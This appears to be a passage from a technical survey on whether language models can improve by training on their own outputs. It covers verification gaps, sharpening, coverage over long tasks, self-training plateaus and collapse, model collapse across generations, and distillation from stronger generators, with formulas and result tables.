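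Experiments with simple simulations called cellular automata showed that computation can increase epiplexity. Each simulation starts with a random row of 64 cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, they kept improving throughout training. All three rules are equally short, so the value of the generated data depended on which computation produced it.

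The order in which the data was written can also matter. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a model that predicts the name at the end has to work it out from the clues. Tasks built backward from an answer, such as SWE-smith's planted bugs, have the same advantage, because the answer is known when the task is created and the model has to find it.

Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task. Computation reveals only what follows from the starting information, so it can find a good chess move but can't determine how a coin landed. AlphaZero also had a reliable check, because the rules of chess determine who won each game.

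### Can a model pick out its own best answers?

A closed loop has no outside check, so the model has to select its own training examples. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this selection helps. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of answers by a generator $f$. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a rating $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the rating into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The answers then follow the distribution

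$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it verifies its own answers, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. By the filtering formula, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 22 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 22 out of 40 points, or 55%.

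Researchers tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. On math problems, the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pretraining, provided the model reasoned before giving a rating. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The ordinary gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models had almost no gap.

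The gap also depended on the task. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Factual accuracy | Factual gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

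The researchers expected little gain on factual questions, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because only the largest models benefited even though a completed grid is easy to check. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model must still be able to do the checking.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already questioned, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, whether models judge their answers better than they produce them. They had each model write several answers and choose the best, then compared its choice with a random pick. In 54 of 56 tests, which covered math, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. On trivia, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 20.2% when it chose, compared with 37.1% for a random pick.

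A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a benefit. On grade-school math, choosing among its own answers raised the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2's score from 44.0% to 46.2%. Song and colleagues found gaps of similar size for the largest Qwen-2 model: 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three judging methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The two studies are compatible if the gap is real but small in large models.

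More capable models may not solve the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those of other model families. This seems to conflict with Song's finding that the relative gap grows, but Song's main experiments used only base models. The later study included models trained to reason, and that training sometimes made the bias worse.

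A model can also learn to judge better. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that first criticizes solutions with access to a reference solution, then learns to give similar criticism without it. Training with this verifier improved the solution-writing model beyond the point where ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. The reference solutions are outside information, so the system did not learn only from its own output.

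### Recognizing facts before recalling them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) followed individual facts through training and reached a different result for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and taught them to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then asked each model to state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version of it.

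The models learned to verify a fact before they learned to state it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When a fact was changed and the models were trained on the new answer, they stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed both as correct. A model that accepts both answers could not reliably remove outdated ones from its own training data.

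GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers. They could verify but not recall better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known ones.

This can fit with Song's near-zero gap on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues mainly showed the model an answer to judge, while Song's models had to choose from answers they had written, so being able to recognize the right answer didn't help if they never wrote it.

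### Moving probability toward favored answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a closed loop can still help. A model can calculate the probability of any answer it is shown, but finding its most probable answer may be hard. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two explanations, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. It starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a "Yes" answer, even though the "No" answer is more probable.

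Self-training can find the better-rated answer by sampling several, keeping the one with the highest rating and training on it. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, because it moves probability toward answers the model already rates highly. In their main analysis, the rating is simply the answer's probability. The cost depends on coverage, which is how much probability the starting model already gives to good answers. If $y^*(x)$ is the top-rated answer to question $x$ and $\pi$ is the starting model, they define

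$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the model writes the top-rated answer to every question once in 100 attempts, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100. The number of samples that sharpening needs grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Methods that only sample and score the model's answers provably can't avoid this dependence in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes do better, but the proof assumes that the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

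The theory does not guarantee that the top-rated answer is correct. But on competition math, one small model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most likely token at each step.

If self-training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, it should help little on problems the model almost never solves. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 22 competition problems that it had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three rounds of training on its own selected answers to other problems improved its results on at most two of the 22, while training on answers from gpt-oss-120b improved its results on 8 to 11. One self-trained version improved on only two even though its training examples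 were selected using known correct answers.

The difference between the methods on the ten problems the model had never solved could have been due to chance. Training also lasted only about 270 updates, so the experiment doesn't show that longer self-training would fail.

### How coverage shrinks with length

Coverage can fall quickly as tasks get longer. The table shows $p^H$ for a model that takes a suitable next step 98% of the time.

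| Steps | Probability of a good result | Average attempts per good result | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 | 22 |
| 300 | 0.23% | 429 | 1,283 |
| 500 | 0.0041% | about 24,400 | about 73,000 |

Halving the error rate to 1% would reduce the average for 500 steps to 152 attempts.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) analyzes models that practice single steps and then attempt whole tasks. The bound on their risk of failure grows with the number of steps, even if practice covers exactly the situations that arise in the full task. The paper also proves that no such bound can be independent of length when a mistake can't be repaired. In a closed-loop experiment from *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model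 got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters but struggled to train itself to solve those with six to eight.

Length in tokens doesn't have to reduce coverage, though. A long answer may contain only a few real decisions, with the rest following almost automatically. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with a source of good responses $\pi$:

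$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

This measure is the chance that a response drawn from $\pi$ is at least $N$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under the model, so lower is better. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when an accurate scorer picks the best of roughly $N$ attempts. In their experiments on finding paths through networks, the measure did not get worse for longer problems, even though the model's total prediction error did.

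But the theory assumes that the pretraining data includes good responses to the task reasonably often. That may not hold for 500-turn conversations, because LongAlign reports that hardly any real examples existed.

Training on gradually longer tasks can reduce the problem. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, this works as efficiently as training on the full task with a reward for every correct step.

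### Why improvement levels off

Song and colleagues repeated self-training on grade-school math, and the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not take noticeably longer. Some of the first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. Models from later rounds were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, which suggests that they had stopped producing some rare correct answers.

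Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, calculated from the probability it gives that answer, and let $U_v$ be its uncertainty about the best of several answers by its own judgement. Lower values are better. With $G = U_s - U_v$, the model assumes that

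$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG-b),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, and the difference shrinks:

$$G(t) = \left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}+\frac{b}{k}.$$

Training shrinks the difference between $U_s$ and $U_v$ that drives improvement. Suppose $U_s$ starts at 10 and $U_v$ at 7, $b/k$ is 1, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. Then $U_s$ approaches 6 and $U_v$ approaches 5. Improvement stops because the model can no longer turn the remaining difference of 1 into better answers.

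The equations fitted ten rounds of training on small models well, but many curves that flatten would also fit ten points. The equations are based on an analogy with physics, not derived from how neural networks learn. They also use a model's certainty as the measure of its ability, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would appear to improve. In these experiments, accuracy did rise with certainty.

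Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a little outside data by replacing some of the model's chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3. In the equations, this lowers $U_v$ and so restores some of the difference. They added the data all in the first round, evenly across the rounds, or all in the eighth round. The table shows accuracy on the training problems, with the last column averaged over the three schedules.

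| Model and problems | Before training | Own answers only | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

Scores differed by at most 2.2 points between schedules, so the timing mattered little, as the equations predict. Outside answers helped only on the harder MATH problems. On GSM8K, DeepSeek solved 91% of the problems, barely more than the small models did after training on their own answers, so its answers could add little.

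An exact outside check doesn't keep gains from self-training from slowing either. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) measured how often at least one of eight attempts passed such a check. The second round of self-training added 1.9 points on easy problems, which could be chance, and 2.8 points on harder ones, where the model had more room to improve.

### Long, open-ended tasks

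The gap formula needs a score for every answer, and there is no agreed way to score a long role-play. Song's experiments also limited answers to 512 tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can judge a story of hundreds of turns, or whether training would reproduce the quality of the stories the model selected.

The probability rating in the sharpening theory also favors short texts, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. If the average factor were 0.5, a 20-token reply would be about a thousand times as probable as a 30-token one. Sun and colleagues divide by length to offset this, but the adjusted rating still favors predictable text. Long role-plays tend to drift toward the usual assistant style, so a model playing a vampire may well rate a polite, generic reply above one that stays in character, and sharpening would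 then make the drift worse.

Coverage of long conversations could be much higher than $0.98^{500}$, because many different replies may be acceptable at each turn and one mistake seldom ruins the rest of the conversation. But measuring that coverage would require a reliable way to recognize a good conversation.

Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. A model may therefore be better at judging writing than at producing it, in which case its judgments could guide self-training. A fixed rubric written by people could add outside information about what readers want. The rubric would have to reward more than consistency and politeness, because the model would learn to produce whatever scored well.

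## How close does self-training come to training with correct answers?

To measure how much worse a model performs when it learns in a closed loop, Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google trained the same model twice, once on its own judgments and once on correct answers (*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*). They used logic puzzles with exactly one solution, which a program can check.

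Each puzzle describes a group of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The task is to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Ben would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be true and Ann would also be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Larger groups make harder puzzles because two people allow four combinations, while eight people allow 256. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies everyone correctly.

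One model plays two roles. As the generator, it writes eight solutions to each puzzle. As the verifier, with a different prompt, it judges each solution 16 times. In the usual setting, a solution counts as good if at least 60% of the judgments call it correct and as bad if at most 40% do. The researchers discard the rest. They then train on pairs of a good solution $y_w$ and a bad solution $y_l$ to the same puzzle $x$, using a method called direct preference optimization, which lowers

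$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the good solution more probable relative to the bad one, or the reverse if the verifier has mixed up the two.

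Qi and colleagues compared four strategies:

1. The model judges its solutions once, on puzzles with two or three people, and trains on the pairs.
2. The verifier also explains what is wrong, and the generator revises its solution up to four times. A pair consists of a rejected solution and the revision that the verifier accepted.
3. The trained model repeats the first strategy on the same puzzles, for up to three rounds.
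4. The model trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the verifier with a program that knew the solutions. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgments | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
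| One round, own judgments and revisions | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Three rounds, own judgments | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, own judgments | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| One round, correct answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, correct answers | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report that self-training falls 8 to 13 points short of training with correct answers. The upper end comes from comparing one round of self-training with two rounds of training on correct answers. With equal numbers of rounds, self-training produced about 62% of the gain from correct answers (9.7 of 15.6 points after one round, and 13.8 of 22.3 after two).

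Correct answers helped most in the second round. When the model judged the easy puzzles itself and received correct answers only for the harder ones, it also reached 53.3%. When it received correct answers only for the easy puzzles, it reached 48.0% at best, probably because it could judge easy puzzles tolerably well but not harder ones. A developer who has only a few checked answers should probably use them for the harder tasks.

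The gap also depended on the model.

| Model | Before training | One round, own judgments | With revisions | One round, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revisions, the 12-billion-parameter model scored within a point of the version trained on correct answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But this comparison covers only one round of training, and a second round with correct answers added almost seven points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

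Revision helps only if a model fixes more solutions than it breaks. In a sample of 100, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 right ones. The smallest model broke about as many as it fixed.

### The hardest puzzles

None of the models trained on puzzles with six to eight people, so these puzzles test whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Self-training doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's score on them, from 10.3% to 20.6%. That nearly matches the 21.4% it reached after one round of training on correct answers to the easiest puzzles.

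Self-training fell behind training with correct answers when the training puzzles became harder. After a first round of self-training, the model scored 17.5% on the hardest puzzles. Training on puzzles with four or five people then raised that score by 3.1 points when the model judged its own solutions, and by 12.3 points when it was given the correct answers. Even with correct answers, the model still failed about 70% of the hardest puzzles.

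Training the 12-billion-parameter model with correct answers to easy puzzles worked no better than training it with its own judgments. Its score on the hardest puzzles rose from 24.4% to 27.5% with revisions and to 27.0% with correct answers. The 1-billion-parameter model started at 1.0% and didn't improve with either.

Gains were smaller on ordinary math. After training on 20,000 self-judged examples, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables. Doubling the number of examples added little and lowered some scores. Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier accepted plausible but flawed reasoning. They couldn't confirm this because many training problems had no answer that a program could check.

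### How good must a model be at the start?

Qi and colleagues suggest that self-training needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles. They base this figure on two Gemma models. One started at 7.8% and barely improved, while the other started at 31.0% and improved a lot, so a threshold could lie anywhere between those accuracies. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen started at 17.3% and gained about a sixth as much from self-training as from training with correct answers, which looks more like a gradual change than a threshold.

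The smallest Gemma started out solving 7.8% of the puzzles on average, barely more than the 7.1% expected from tossing a coin for each person, so it had almost no skill to strengthen. The average also includes hard puzzles that were not in the training set. On the puzzles with two or three people, the three models started at 21%, 41% and 62%, which may better indicate how useful their solutions were as training data.

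The verifier didn't have to be very accurate. On 100 solutions, half of them correct, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 55% before training and 72% after one round. The smallest model's rose from 51% to 57%. At the start, the smallest model also recognized only 16 of the 50 correct solutions, compared with 26 for the 4-billion-parameter model, so it had fewer good examples to learn from. The verifier's accuracy also depends on its prompt. On another sample, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma judged 68% of solutions correctly with a prompt written for these puzzles and 90% with a general one.

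Self-training can do harm when the model starts out weak. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The model attempts a task several times without being told which attempts worked. The method picks the attempt in which the model was most confident, then rewards the other attempts for resembling that attempt or the most confident earlier ones.

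| Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 63.6% | 84.0% |
| Object tasks, one demonstration | 54.9% | 74.6% |
| Goal tasks, one demonstration | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| Long tasks, one demonstration | 17.3% | 11.0% |
| Long tasks, all demonstrations | 86.5% | 95.3% |
| Lifting a pot with two arms | 10.1% | 39.8% |
| Stacking bowls with two arms | 40.6% | 59.0% |

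Chen and colleagues attribute the decline on long tasks to the weak starting model. They argue that its attempts were so poor that similarity to the most confident one was meaningless, so the model drifted randomly during training. They call this a "prior threshold", but a model that started with an even lower success rate at lifting a pot improved by almost 30 points. That task takes only 100 to 130 steps, so the necessary starting level probably depends on task length. The comparison is loose because the two-armed tasks come from a different benchmark. Still, LongAlign described the same combination that failed here, a long task and a model that was poor at it.

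Model size is not a reliable guide either. Qi and colleagues note that other projects improved models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards that required no correct answers, and a small model succeeded where a larger one failed. The most successful reward favored short responses. The table shows average scores on six math tests.

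| Model | Before training | Rewarded for short responses | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.7% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | Got worse from the start | 26.4% |

Rewarding brevity can't teach a model math. The larger Qwen model started below the smaller one, which suggests that the starting scores understated what both could do. Both models were using a mode that produces long reasoning, and some responses may have hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Llama gained little even from training with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also stopped each run when its accuracy on a separate set of problems peaked, and they needed correct answers to find that peak.

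### Early gains, then a fall

Without such a stopping rule, the gains often disappear. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 math problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority answer, as in R-Zero. At first, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy fell after about 1,000 updates.

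Their theory explains both phases. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer after $k$ updates, and let $\beta$ control how far each update may move the model. In the ideal case, every update multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Suppose the majority answer starts at 40% and its odds double at each step. Its probability rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, which makes the model much more reliable if that answer is right. If the right answer is a different one that started at 30%, its probability falls to about 4%. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

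Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole response made responses too short, and rewarding average certainty per token led to repetition. Training with majority voting as the reward failed more slowly.

Training on 512 or more problems caused collapse within 600 updates, but training on 32 or 128 did not. In one experiment with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model improved on other math tests. The wrong answers can't have taught it the right ones, so training presumably made it more confident on problems where it already favored the correct answer.

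He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) disputes this, reporting that models that start confident never collapse, even in much longer training. It traces collapse to a shared direction in which different problems push the model. Removing this direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This would also explain why small training sets are safer, because fewer problems push the model that way.

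How long a model lasts before collapsing may be a better test of readiness than its starting accuracy. Among the seven models He et al. studied, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers.

In another experiment, the model checked its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It kept improving, and an instruction-tuned version's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The model's judgments were more useful than its confidence because combinations are easy to check.

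### What happens over many generations?

Models may also deteriorate if each generation trains on text generated by the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows and no longer resembles the original data.

Random sampling alone can cause this. If a phrase has probability $q$ and a model writes $M$ independent samples, the chance that the phrase never appears is

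$$(1-q)^M.$$

A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. If it is absent and the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its data, the phrase can never return. Other errors come from models that can't represent the data exactly and from imperfect training.

In the language experiment, a model with 125 million parameters wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, and each new generation trained on the previous generation's continuations. Performance declined noticeably when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they mixed 10% of it back in each time. They generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which already favors common phrasing, so ordinary sampling might lose rare content more slowly.

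*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replied that collapse does not occur if generated data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates the next batch around its estimate, and each batch adds a random error with variance $v$. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after $n$ generations the variance is $nv$. If all the batches stay in the training set, the $n$th one is only $1/n$ of the data, and the variance is

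$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data gives a variance of $100v$, and keeping it gives about $1.63v$.

Later papers still reach opposite conclusions, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse even if its errors stop growing, so the proof and Gerstgrasser's result can both be correct. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable only when models train on synthetic data alone.

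Some of the fastest reported declines may be due to a software setting. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own text for three generations. When the same random seed, which fixes the random choices made during sampling, was reused, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. When the seed changed each time, the share ended at 95%. With the reused seed, every text in a batch received the same random choices, so unrelated texts contained the same phrases. Training made those phrases more likely, and the next generation's identical random choices favored them again.

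Giving each text its own seed prevented this in all seven affected models, but it didn't make self-training safe. With separate seeds, five of the eight models Liu and Han tested changed slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations even though their wording stayed varied.

Larger models also fail to improve when they train on their own unselected text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and trained on them. It wrote either with no prompt or by continuing the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. Selecting text by how predictable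 it was to the model did not produce a gain either.

These losses are small, and even real text did not always help. A billion tokens from the developers' own second-stage training data raised the smaller model's average to 60.6, but the larger model's stayed at 65.3. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from pipelines that people designed, with carefully chosen prompts and filters, but they didn't test such a pipeline. Qi's results only partly fit this view. People chose the puzzles and wrote the verifier's instructions, but the model made every judgment and still improved.

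### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Training with correct answers works better than training with a model's own judgments, but it may also be limited. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checked answers can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

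A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning often improved results on single attempts, but the number of problems solved within many attempts stayed the same or fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss occurs on problems the starting model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach and drops others that would sometimes have worked. The paper's remedy protects these other approaches but doesn't find new ones.

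Self-training has the same limit. Over three rounds, Qi's 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 44.1% on single attempts at the logic puzzles, but its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, pass@32 stayed at about 94%.

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. The curriculum paper accepts that standard training stalls on problems the model never solves, but argues that some outside structure, such as Motwani's gradually longer chains of math problems, can get training past that point.

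The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Failing 100 or even 1,000 times doesn't prove that a model could never solve a problem. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it has only a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in 1,000 tries, so a method that makes success routine will look as if it has created a new ability. In practice, a success rate that low is useless for generating correct 500-step examples.

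## Does a stronger generator produce better training data?

If a model almost never succeeds at a task, the obvious remedy is to have a stronger model write the training data. LongAlign's explanation similarly assumes that a model that is poor at a task will also write poor data for it. Earlier results are mixed. GPT-3 did 10% better when a stronger model had rewritten its training answers, but larger role-playing models were no better at simulating users for training assistants.

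### Copying ChatGPT

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

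Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Model | No ChatGPT data | General conversations | Questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training on general conversations made the models worse at recalling facts, but training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers of the right kind closed much of the gap. More general data also didn't improve coding or math, but a larger base model did.

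The crowd workers had probably responded to style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. When someone asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, the trained model wrote an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong. Like the LIMA team, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's ability comes mainly from pretraining. They also warned that training a model on answers it hasn't already learned may teach it to guess.

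Later work showed that distillation can do more when the student learns from reasoning traces, which record the steps that lead to an answer, instead of copying only the conclusion. The datasets also grew, and OpenThoughts 3 has over 60 times as many tokens as the largest set in the imitation study. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 100,000 generated agent runs, raising its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. These benchmarks check results, so better style can't explain the gain.

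The model with the best scores isn't always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared reasoning traces from several models. DeepSeek-R1 beat the smaller QwQ-32B on several benchmarks, by as much as 23% on one set of exam questions, but models trained on QwQ's traces outperformed those trained on R1's by an average of 1.9% in coding and 2.6% in math.

### Measuring a generator by its student

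Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, introduced AgoraBench, which compares generators by how much their students improve. Every student starts as the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the reference is Meta's own instruction-tuned version. If $s$ is a model's test score, the measure is

$$\text{gap recovered} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{base}}}.$$

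If the base model scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 50, the generator has recovered 50% of the gap.

Six generators each produced sets of 10,000 examples for math, coding and general instructions. For each subject, they did three jobs: creating new tasks with answers, answering existing tasks, and improving existing examples. The researchers trained on the unfiltered data. The table shows the average gap recovered for each job and each generator's own average on standard benchmarks.

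| Generator | Own benchmark average | New tasks and answers | Answers only | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% |
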